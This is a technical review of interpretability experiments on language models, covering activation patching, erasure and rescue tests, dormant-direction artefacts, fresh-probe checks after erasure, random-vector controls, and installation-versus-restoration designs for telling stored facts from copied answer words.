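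To test whether the patched vector held the answer word or a pointer to it, Gur-Arieh and colleagues changed the donor's answer to "cod", a word absent from the recipient's prompt. With a pointer, the model would have nothing to copy, but with the word itself, it could still output "cod". In Gemma-2-2B, patching the last layer before the model fetches its answer did not produce "cod", although the same patch often produced the donor's answer in the original pairs. Patching one layer later did produce "cod". This shows that the model can output a word missing from its prompt, so the earlier vector evidently held a pointer.

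Position alone explains the model's output poorly in long lists. With 20 pairs, it determined the output for items near the start and end of the list, but accounted for only about 20% of outputs in the middle. Many of the other outputs in the middle were items close to the one that position predicted, so counting only exact matches would understate how much the model relies on position. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) repeated the position test in Gemma-2-2B and found a similar drop in the middle of the list.

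The mixture also depends on how a model represents word order. Many models use rotary position encoding, which rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on the token's position. Enouen and Galhotra (2026), in *Shifting Mechanisms*, ran the same kind of patch on 22 models. Position was the most common of the three signals in all 13 models that apply one rotary encoding throughout. In the nine that vary the encoding between layers, the name or the pointer was more common than position. Position accounted for 65% of the outputs that fitted one of the three signals in Qwen2.5-72B, and 22% in Gemma-4 2B.

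These models differ in many other ways, but Enouen and Galhotra also compared small models that differed only in their attention design. Removing the rotary encoding from the layers that can read the whole prompt halved or nearly halved the ratio of position to the other two signals. A result about position in one family of models may therefore not hold in another.

### Position against name in the indirect-object task

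A similar ambiguity arises in a standard test of GPT-2 Small, a much-studied early model. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the right answer is "Mary", the name that appears only once. To rule out "John", the model could carry either the name itself or its position as the second name.

A donor that begins "When John and Mary" and again repeats John would separate the name signal from the position signal. Copying its name signal should leave the recipient's answer as "Mary", because that signal still rules out John. Copying its position signal should change the answer to "John", because that signal rules out the first name, which is Mary in the recipient. Subspace edits can test this only if name and position lie in different subspaces.

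In *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, Huang and Hahn (2025) tested how far different kinds of information separate in this way. They divided the residual stream into subspaces without specifying what each should contain, by rotating the space until states had close neighbours within each subspace. They then changed one kind of information in the prompt at a time, patched each subspace, and measured how unevenly the effects were spread across subspaces. On their scale, 0 means every subspace had the same effect, and values near 1 mean almost all of the effect came from one.

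The scores on four tests from the indirect-object task were 0.89, 0.71, 0.63 and 0.50, compared with 0.32 to 0.36 for a random division. Some information was therefore concentrated in one subspace, but in the tests with lower scores it was spread over several. In those tests, patching one subspace would transfer only part of the name or position, so the patch could fail even if the model uses that information.

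### Switches between copying and recalling

Now suppose the Dallas question follows a false sentence, "The capital of Texas is Houston". The model can copy "Houston" from the prompt or recall "Austin" from training. Let a component s decide between them:

word scores = s × (scores from the prompt) + (1 − s) × (scores from memory)

If the prompt gives "Houston" a score of 10 and memory gives "Austin" a score of 8, the model answers "Austin" at s = 0. Erasing the component by setting s to its average, 0.5, leaves scores of 5 and 4, so the model answers "Houston". Restoring s = 0 brings back "Austin". Using the value of s from a donor question about Oakland, or about France, would also bring back "Austin" if that question had s = 0.

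Minder, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, found a component of this kind in Llama-3.1, Mistral and Gemma-2 models. They trained the models to follow an instruction either to use or to ignore a statement such as "The capital of France is London". In each model, a single direction in one layer controlled which source the model used. The same direction also worked in versions of the model without this training. One direction supplies only one number per state, and in models that did the task well, that number had two distinct values, one for each instruction, so it couldn't specify whether the answer was Paris, Rome or Austin.

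Shao and colleagues found that a component from a different question could rescue a lost answer. A shared switch would produce that result, but their experiment doesn't show that the component was one.

In *To Copy or Not to Copy*, Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026) built a switch vector from questions about 27 relations, such as a place's continent or a person's place of death. For each question, they wrote two contexts containing the same wrong answer. The relevant context stated it as a fact about the subject, for example that Elkhorn Ridge is in the Americas (it is in Antarctica). The irrelevant context used the word in an unrelated sentence about gardening. They subtracted the average state for the relevant contexts from the average for the irrelevant ones. Each wrong answer appears in both averages, so the word itself should largely cancel out.

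Adding 30 times this vector at the wrong answer's position made the models ignore a convincing false context. On one benchmark, the edit raised the share of true answers from almost zero to 66% in Gemma2-2B, 74% in T5Gemma-2B and 25% in the smaller OLMo-2 1B, at each model's best layer. The vector can't contain all these answers, so they must come from the models' memory.

However, such a large addition may simply damage the wrong answer's representation until the model can't copy it, so this result doesn't prove that the vector is a switch. The edit worked only at that word's position and made the text less fluent, which fits the damage explanation. The opposite edit is better evidence of a switch, because damage to a word is unlikely to make a model copy it more often. On another benchmark, subtracting three times the vector made the models copy a wrong answer from a vague context in up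 to 38%, 39% and 17% of cases.

Tang and colleagues found that when a prompt says to remove an object from a box, the model tags the object's token, which makes the token a less likely output whichever box the question is about. For example, if the hat is in Box 3 and the prompt says "Remove the hat from Box 0", the hat should stay in Box 3. CodeLlama wrongly left out the object in 84% of such prompts, and erasing the tag at one layer brought it back in 66% of these failures. An erasure can therefore also restore an answer, in this case by removing something that suppressed it.

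### The relocation test

To find out what a component carries, the experimenter can move or rename items in the recipient's prompt and check whether the output follows the position, the old word or the fact. Invented answers work best, as in Mazaheri's random tables. Suppose the donor lists four states with codes, starting with "California: M", and asks for the code of the state containing Oakland. Its answer is M, in first position. The recipient asks for the code of the state containing Dallas, and the experimenter prepares several versions of its list:

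| Recipient's list | Position | Fact (California) | Answer word | Pointer to the answer word | Switch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ohio K, Texas V, California R, Nevada J | K | R | M | no match | V |
| Nevada J, Texas V, California R, Ohio K | J | R | M | no match | V |
| Ohio K, Texas V, California S, Nevada J | K | S | M | no match | V |
| Ohio K, Texas V, California R, Nevada M | K | R | M | M | V |

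The second list moves Ohio and Nevada, the third gives California a new code, and the fourth adds the donor's answer. California must not be first in the recipient's list, because then the position and the fact would predict the same code. The last column assumes a switch that allows copying from the list. V is also the original answer, so it counts only if erasure first destroyed it and a random component didn't restore it.

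The closest published experiments are in Yufa Zhou's *The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (2026). Each prompt lists four facts, such as "Petra eats the buckwheat", and asks what one person eats. The donor prompt lists different people and foods and asks about a different position in the list than the recipient prompt does. Zhou replaced the whole vector at the recipient's last token with the donor's. Qwen2.5-7B then gave the food from the recipient's list at the donor's position in 80.9% of cases, Gemma-3-4B in 72.0% and Llama-3.1-8B in 51.3%. When the donor's question was instead about the recipient's original position, the models gave those same foods in only 1.7%, 13.9% and 6.1% of cases. Because there were four foods to choose from, a signal meaning "the other one" can't explain the results.

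Zhou also moved the facts. The original list was:

1. Alice eats the apple.
2. Alice carries the pear.
3. Bob eats the plum.
4. Bob carries the peach.

Changing the question from what Alice eats to what Bob eats moves the target from position 1 to position 3. Averaging the change in the model's state over other lists gives a vector for this move. In one of the new orders, "Bob eats the plum" comes last, so reaching it requires the vector for moving from 1 to 4. If the 1-to-3 vector encoded the change from Alice to Bob, it should still work here. The table shows how often each edit produced the right answer to the question about the other person, averaged over two new orders. The ceiling is the result of replacing the last token's state with the recipient's own state for that question.

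| Model | Vector for the old positions | Vector for the new positions | Ceiling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.0% | 69.7% | 90.2% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 17.6% | 40.8% | 79.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.2% | 15.7% | 29.8% |

The vector for the new positions worked better in all three models, most clearly in Qwen. Even the ceiling was low in Llama, so the test is less informative about that model.

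The relevant position is that of the fact, not the name. In "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear", Carol is the third name but belongs to the second fact. On lists like this in Qwen, a vector chosen by fact order selected the intended food in 65.3% of cases, while one chosen by name order never did.

The result of a relocation test can change from one layer to the next. In Gemma, adding a position vector still selected the intended food in 44.3% of cases at layer 22, but never at layer 23. At layer 23, inserting a donor's whole state made the answer begin with the donor's first word in 67.0% of cases. Some answers were mixtures, such as "baked apple crumble", with the first word from the donor's food and the rest from the recipient's.

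## Interventions that succeed or fail for other reasons

The unedited model uses position signals and switches, but an edit can also change the answer through directions the model doesn't normally use. An erasure can also leave "Austin" intact because it didn't remove what the experimenter meant to remove.

### Dormant directions

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* describes how a patch can work through directions that contribute nothing to the normal answer. Take two directions of length one, at right angles to each other:

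- a disconnected direction n, along which the Dallas and Oakland runs differ, but which has no effect on later computation;
- a dormant direction m, which would change the answer, but along which the two runs have the same value.

Patching along either one alone does nothing. Now let v = (n + m)/√2. For a single direction, the usual rescue edit is h + [(d − h) · v]v, where h is the recipient's state and d the donor's. Because d and h don't differ along m, the result is

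patched state = h + ½[(d − h) · n](n + m)

The difference along n, which had no effect, has become a change along m, which does.

Suppose a state has two numbers. The first is 4 in the Dallas run and −4 in the Oakland run, and later layers ignore it. The second is 0 in both runs. Other parts of the model give "Austin" a lead of 1 over "Sacramento" in the Dallas run, and later layers add the second number to that lead. With an average state of (0, 0), the edits have these effects:

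| Edit to the Dallas run | State | Lead of "Austin" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | (4, 0) | 1 |
| Erasure along v | (2, −2) | −1 |
| Rescue along v, Dallas donor | (4, 0) | 1 |
| Rescue along v, Oakland donor | (0, −4) | −3 |
| Whole-state patch, Oakland donor | (−4, 0) | 1 |

The direction v passes every stage of an erasure-and-rescue experiment, although neither number contributes to the answer in a normal run. Patching in the donor's whole state reveals the problem, because it doesn't rescue the answer, while patching in only the donor's component along v does.

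An MLP layer, the part of a transformer layer that processes each token position separately, has many disconnected directions. In GPT-2 Small, it computes 3,072 numbers, and a matrix then reduces them to 768, so at least 2,304 independent directions have no effect on the layer's output.

The row-space test removes these dimensions. It splits v into the part the matrix ignores and the part in the matrix's row space, then repeats the patch with only the row-space part. In the example, this leaves only the second number, which is the same in the donor and the recipient, so the lead stays at 1.

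The paper applied the test to the indirect-object task, using directions trained to carry the order of the two names. The table shows how much of the correct name's lead each patch removed. A value above 100% means that the wrong name leads on average.

| Location in GPT-2 Small | Trained direction | Row-space part | Whole state at that location |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MLP layer 8 | 47% | 14% | −8% |
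| Residual stream after layer 8 | 141% | 128% | 124% |

The residual-stream direction passes the test, but the MLP direction mostly fails it. Every direction in the residual stream mattered to at least one later layer, so the paper kept only what three important attention heads read. The paper recommends searching in the residual stream because all information at that position passes through it.

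The factual-recall experiment used the larger GPT-2 XL. For pairs of facts such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum, it used gradient descent to search for one direction in an MLP layer that would transfer the donor's answer. Patching along that direction could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The effect disappeared when only the direction's row-space part was kept, and patching the layer's whole activation barely changed the scores.

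### The dispute over the word "illusion"

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, accept Makelov et al.'s geometry but reject their conclusion. They argue that nothing keeps earlier layers from using directions that the next step ignores, so even a faithful representation will usually have a component along them. They consider the result a fact about distributed representations. Geiger also co-authored the 2024 conference version of Makelov et al.'s paper, and the two sides' measurements on the name task largely agree.

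Their counterexample is a toy network from the original paper. It turns an input x into (x, 0, x), then outputs twice the second number plus the third, which is x. The third number carries the input, and patching it from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1 changes the output to 5. By their calculation, patching only the row-space part changes the output to just 1.8, so a faithful direction would fail the test.

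This calculation leaves the row-space part at its reduced length, but patching the subspace it spans requires a unit vector, here (0, 2, 1)/√5. The donor and recipient differ by (4, 0, 4), so the patch adds (0, 1.6, 0.8) and the output rises by 4, to the full 5. Rescaling therefore removes the loss in this network, although Wu and colleagues state that it would make the loss worse.

The supposedly illusory direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 also passes after rescaling. The toy network has only one output number, so every direction with any effect has the same row-space part. This means the network can't show whether the test separates faithful directions from illusory ones. The test is more informative in GPT-2 Small, where the row space has hundreds of dimensions.

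Wu and colleagues have a stronger objection to the factual-recall experiment, which trained each direction on a single pair of facts. The training rewarded any direction that returned the donor's answer, so finding one would be unsurprising. They recommend training each direction on many facts and testing it on others. In the Dallas case, a direction trained only to turn "Austin" into "Sacramento" may only replace one word with the other.

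They also regard the MLP direction in the name task as a failure to find any structure, because it changed the model's choice in only 4.2% of cases. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* had already argued that several components usually share such a signal, so removing nearly half the lead through just one of them is a large effect.

The best evidence on whether the unedited model uses such a direction comes from a test with random weights. The original paper searched for a direction in an MLP layer with random weights, patched along it, and added the resulting change to the real layer's output. This worked even better than patching the direction found in the trained layer. A random layer can't have learned to represent name order, so a successful patch inside an MLP layer is weak evidence that the layer represents it.

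The original paper's argument implies that a successful rescue inside an MLP layer may be evidence of neither a content representation nor a copied answer token. On Wu and colleagues' view, the rescue reflects real structure, but the experimenter still has to show that it generalises beyond the trained pairs.

A dormant direction can make a patch look as if it carries either a content representation or a copied answer token. Suppose n separates Texan from Californian runs and m directly raises the score of "Sacramento". Patching from a donor prompt whose only question is which state contains Oakland will then produce "Sacramento", as if later layers had computed it. If m instead raises the score of "California", the same donor will appear to have supplied a copied word. Changing the recipient's question helps, as do the row-space test and the whole-state patch. If the edit still favours "Sacramento"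 when the question is about California's nickname, it is not supplying a fact for later layers to use.

### Erasures that leave the fact readable

Suppose a state stores the fact twice, as (y, y), and a probe learns to read the first number. Erasing that number leaves (0, y). The original probe fails, but a new one can read the second number perfectly. Whether "Austin" disappears depends on which number the later layers read, but the erasure hasn't removed Texas in either case.

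Jiang checked for this by training a fresh probe after each erasure. The experiments used five kinds of small network and three tasks, which were to track whether the number of ones so far is odd or even (parity), the result of successive shuffles of three objects, and bracket depth. After one direction was erased, the fresh probe came within 0.02 of the original accuracy in 58 of 60 trained models. On the bracket task, the same erasure removed close to a third of the task accuracy, even though the depth was still fully readable.

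Jiang then repeated the process, erasing one probe direction after another until a fresh linear probe did no better than chance or 100 of the 128 dimensions were gone. On parity and shuffling, erasing a single direction had cost at most 4.9%. The larger erasure cost 0.78 to 0.98 of the above-chance accuracy in nine of the ten combinations of task and network, while random subspaces of equal size cost at most 0.04. Some of the averages over four training runs were:

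| Task and network | Directions erased | Fresh probe's accuracy | Chance | Share of task accuracy lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parity, transformer | 96 | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Parity, LSTM | 100 | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.97 |
| Parity, Mamba-2 | 66 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.97 |
| Parity, Mamba | 72 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Shuffles, Mamba-2 | 77 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.98 |

The LSTM and the Mamba models process text through a running state instead of attention. After erasure, the LSTM lost almost all of its performance, although a newly trained probe could still read the parity 86% of the time. In seven of the ten combinations, some runs reached the limit of 100 erased directions before the probe fell to chance. The performance losses in these combinations show that the networks relied on the erased directions, but not that they failed because the information was gone.

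One of the four Mamba runs on parity showed the opposite result. Erasing 23 directions reduced a fresh probe's accuracy to 51.4%, but the network lost no accuracy. The correct output on this task is the parity itself, so the vector must still have contained it in some usable form. Later layers could not have reconstructed it, because the erasure was at the last layer. Jiang notes that information can survive in a nonlinear form that a linear probe misses.

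*MANCE* (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, 2026) periodically retrains a nonlinear probe during erasure, because removing the easiest signal can expose what remains. Retraining the probe would also be useful before interpreting an answer that survives erasure.

In all three of Jiang's tasks, the erased quantity is also the required output, so the results can't separate content from an answer token. In the Dallas question, the possible outcomes would mean:

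| Fresh probe after erasing Texas | "Austin" | Consequence for the two readings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Still finds Texas | Survives | Neither is ruled out, because the model may use what remains |
| Still finds Texas | Disappears | The model used the erased directions, either for the fact or for the word |
| Finds nothing | Disappears | The model needed something in the subspace, which may include "Austin" |
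| Finds nothing | Survives | The model may use a nonlinear form, another position or a direct link from Dallas |

Incomplete erasure can therefore make either a fact or an answer word look unnecessary. It also complicates a rescue, because what remains of the Texas component competes with the inserted California component. The model may fail to produce "Sacramento" only because the original fact was still stronger.

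### Recoveries that survive a random vector

Inserting a vector can also restore an answer by disturbing whatever was preventing it. The 20.7% recovery rate with random vectors in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* is the end point of a broader control, which rotated the inserted vector towards a random direction while keeping its length. For an inserted state h and a random direction u of length one, at right angles to h:

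rotated state = |h|[αh/|h| + √(1 − α²)u]

Here α is the cosine between the rotated and original states. At α = 0.5, only a quarter of the squared length lies along the original direction. The control covered 100 maths problems and about 65,000 patches in Llama 3.1 8B, all of which had led to the correct answer before rotation:

| α | Patches that still led to the correct answer |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 100% |
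| 0.75 | 82.5% |
| 0.5 | 67.0% |
| 0.25 | 33.3% |
| 0 | 20.7% |

The decline shows that the direction of the inserted vector matters for most of the recoveries.

Some rescues still work when a random vector replaces the original patch, probably because the recipient's prompt told the model to answer without showing steps. Llama solved 8.7% of the problems under that instruction, compared with 84.6% when it wrote out its reasoning. After the original patches, it was right 62.5% of the time when it wrote full reasoning and 10.8% when it gave only an answer. A random vector may disrupt the instruction, and the model then solves the problem from the question in its prompt.

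The 20.7% isn't a floor for patching in general, because the control was run only where the original patch had succeeded. Problems with many successful patches also counted more often, and these may be the easier ones. Across all the original patches, average success was between 20% and 31% in early, middle and late layers. A fair comparison would insert random vectors everywhere the original patches were tried, including where they failed.

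When the donor and recipient have the same answer, a generic disturbance can look like a restored fact or a restored answer word. The norm-matched control therefore works best with a donor that has a different fact.

### When later layers rebuild the original

Later layers can also rebuild an erased fact from the prompt, which is how Wang and Reid explained the answers that survived erasure in Ouro. Components that are normally inactive may take over instead. Either process can override an inserted California component and return the output to "Austin".

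Rebuilding mainly produces false failures, which can affect the two readings unequally. An inserted fact has to persist until later layers can compute with it, whereas an answer word inserted near the output has to persist through only a few layers. Rebuilding can therefore make the answer-token reading look stronger than it is. Repeating the edit over several layers helps detect this. So does holding the complementary component fixed, which Gurnee and colleagues did in Claude.

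In *Does the Workspace Do the Work?*, He and Wu (2026) show how an erasure can miss a component that the model uses. They built small language models whose modules exchange messages through a shared channel, the workspace. One module has information about who holds each object, and another has information about where each person is, so answering "Where is the football?" requires both.

Two of these models used the workspace message when it was present but could mostly answer without it. They had a second route between the modules, and the workspace was switched off half the time during training. With the workspace switched off after training, they lost only 22 and 6 of 512 answers. But replacing a workspace message with one from another prompt produced the answer computed from the inserted message in 76 and 134 cases, compared with 3 and 2 for random changes of the same size.

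### Separating installation from restoration

He and Wu also tested whether a message works by changing what the receiving module looks up. In the recipient prompt of their example, the football is with Jeff in the room, and Bill is at the hospital. The donor prompt has Bill in the kitchen with the football. If the donor's message has no effect on the receiver, the answer is "room". If the receiver only passes on the donor's answer, the answer is "kitchen". If it looks up Bill in its own records, the answer is "hospital".

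In the four main models, which have no second route, the inserted message produced the looked-up answer in 97.2% of 2,048 cases, compared with 0.4% without it. The test can also detect copying. Two other models had the same architecture but different training data, and a standard patch made both give the donor's answer every time. But when copying and lookup predicted different words, one model copied in 511 of 512 cases and the other looked up the answer in all 512.

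The message could act through the receiver's queries, which select a record, or change the receiver's state directly. He and Wu therefore varied the message and the queries separately. In restoration, they kept the donor's message but put back the recipient's original queries. In installation, they kept the original message but inserted the queries that the donor's message had produced.

Let m be the rate of the looked-up answer. Its first index is 1 if the donor's message is present, and its second is 1 if the changed queries are present. The total effect is then:

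m₁₁ − m₀₀ = (m₀₁ − m₀₀) + (m₁₀ − m₀₀) + (m₁₁ − m₁₀ − m₀₁ + m₀₀)

The first term is the effect of the queries alone, which installation measures. The second is the effect of the message with the original queries, which restoration measures. The third is their interaction. In simple cases where the answer appears either always (1) or never (0), the rates would be:

| How the answer arises | m₀₀ | m₁₀ (restoration) | m₀₁ (installation) | m₁₁ | Interaction |
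| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Queries alone | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Message and queries both needed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Either one is enough | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

Restoration alone can't distinguish the first two rows, and installation alone can't distinguish the first from the third.

The main models matched the first row almost exactly. Restoration returned the original output in 2,047 of 2,048 cases, and installation reproduced the full effect of the donor's message in the same number. Random query changes of the same size left 93% to 97% of the message's effect in place, so restoration didn't work just by disturbing the query.

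The result is this clean partly because the architecture's output stage directly reads the record that the receiver retrieves. Four models without that direct connection still passed both tests in at least 98.8% of the cases that the donor's messages changed.

In the Dallas question, the "message" would be the inserted California component, and the "queries" would be a later part of the computation that responds to it. If restoring that later part brings back "Austin" and installing it alone produces "Sacramento", the fact acts through it. This design can reveal a backup route that would otherwise hide the effect of either a fact or a copied word. It still needs donors for which copying and computing predict different outputs, because a copied word could also act through the later part.

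He and Wu tried the approach on one ordinary language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which had to generate a name and later look it up in a table of codes. Inserting another name's representation raised the number of looked-up answers from 12 to 71 of 128. Here the tests restored or installed the attention weights that determine where in the table the model reads. Both tests succeeded in 70 of the 72 cases that the insertion had changed, compared with 2 of 72 for random weights.
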